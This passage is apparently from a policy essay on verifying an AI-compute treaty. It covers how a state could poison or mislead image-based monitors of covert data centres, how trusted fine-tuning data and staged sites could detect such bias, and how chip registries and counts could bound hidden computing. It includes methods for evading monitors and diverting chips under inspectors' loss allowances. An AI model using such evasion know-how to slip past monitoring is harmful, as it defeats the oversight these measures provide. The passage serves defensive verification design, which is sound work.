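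The list would include both the real but misleading warehouses and the covert cluster they were meant to hide, and an analyst might not be able to tell them apart. If inspectors chose 18 of the 420 at random, they would have about a 4% chance of reaching the cluster that year. The list would at least show how many such warehouses had appeared and where, which might be enough to start an inquiry.

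The method fails if the state disguises its cluster well enough to fool the foreign-trained model too. Neither model would then flag the building, and no analyst would see it. The method also fails if both models were built from the same general model and that model was trained on images of the country. To prevent this, the operators would have to train a separate general model without the state's data, at considerable expense.

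### Trusted data and staged sites

Fine-tuning on trusted data can weaken a backdoor, much as further clean training did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Truong and colleagues first trained their classifiers on 76% of each image dataset, including some poisoned images, and then briefly on another 19% known to be clean. This made the backdoors much less effective without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. But one model design still made the error the attacker had chosen almost 20% of the time when the trigger was a black square.

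A treaty body would have trouble assembling trusted data on that scale. At 18 inspections a year, it would have visited only 90 buildings after five years, and the state might have refused access to the buildings most useful to inspect. Trusted data also can't correct a bias that rests on a true pattern. If inspectors visited a random sample of over-equipped warehouses, they would accurately report that nearly all were just warehouses, and fine-tuning on those reports would strengthen the bias.

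Staged sites would be more useful here, because the operators could keep images of them out of training and run the same images through the monitor after every update. If the average score fell from 0.9 to 0.6 over five updates, retraining must have caused the fall, because the images had not changed. The operators could then go back to an earlier version of the monitor and look for the data responsible.

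Once the sites exist, this check costs almost nothing to repeat. It would also detect an unplanned loss of recall. Its main limit is that staged sites in a friendly country might not look like buildings in the inspected state, so the check could miss a bias confined to that state's buildings. The operators would also have to keep the sites secret. Harack and colleagues similarly recommend open infrastructure but secret tests for verification in general.

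### Counting chips instead

All these measures are meant to protect what a monitor has learned about a country. A verifier could also rely on evidence it can interpret without knowing what is normal for that country. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, and only one of them, national intelligence, might depend on a monitor of this kind.

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than data centres. They note that small sites are hard to detect, and that more than 80% of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search for data centres would turn up mostly irrelevant ones. Chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate, and fewer than 20 factories were involved in making the advanced ones. In their plan, inspectors would locate the chips, starting from the factories or from declarations, and then make sure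 they stay in place.

The simplest way to keep track of chips is to count them and install cameras. A registry could give each chip an identity, and Harack and colleagues mention that gluing glitter to the hardware and photographing the pattern is a cheap way to do this. Chips could also report their own location by answering messages from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the sender is near the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, so the method fails if the state can extract the key and use it elsewhere.

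Once most chips have a known location, the verifier can set an upper limit on hidden computing without finding a single building. If $P$ is the number of chips that known factories have produced, $S$ the number made in secret, and $D$ the number that inspectors have accounted for or confirmed destroyed, the number that could be in covert clusters is at most

$$P + S - D.$$

Harack and colleagues make the same argument in words and identify secret production as its weak point. They expect secret production to be limited, because money and engineers that a country puts into known factories are not available for secret ones. The tools are also scarce, since only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

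The count would have to be very accurate. *How to Catch a GPU* put total production so far at 20.2 million AI chips, and 100,000 chips are only 0.5% of that. Inspectors could not re-examine millions of chips often, so they would have to rely on cameras, sealed equipment and random checks between full inspections. They would also have to begin with the chips companies sold before any registry existed, some of which are already missing.

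Misleading warehouses don't change a chip count, but a patient state could exploit small errors in it. If a country has 5 million registered chips and inspectors accept an unexplained loss of 0.4% each year as breakage and bad paperwork, the state could remove 20,000 chips a year within that allowance. After five years, it would have enough for a 100,000-chip cluster. To prevent this, inspectors would have to keep every missing chip on the books until someone found it or proved it no longer existed.
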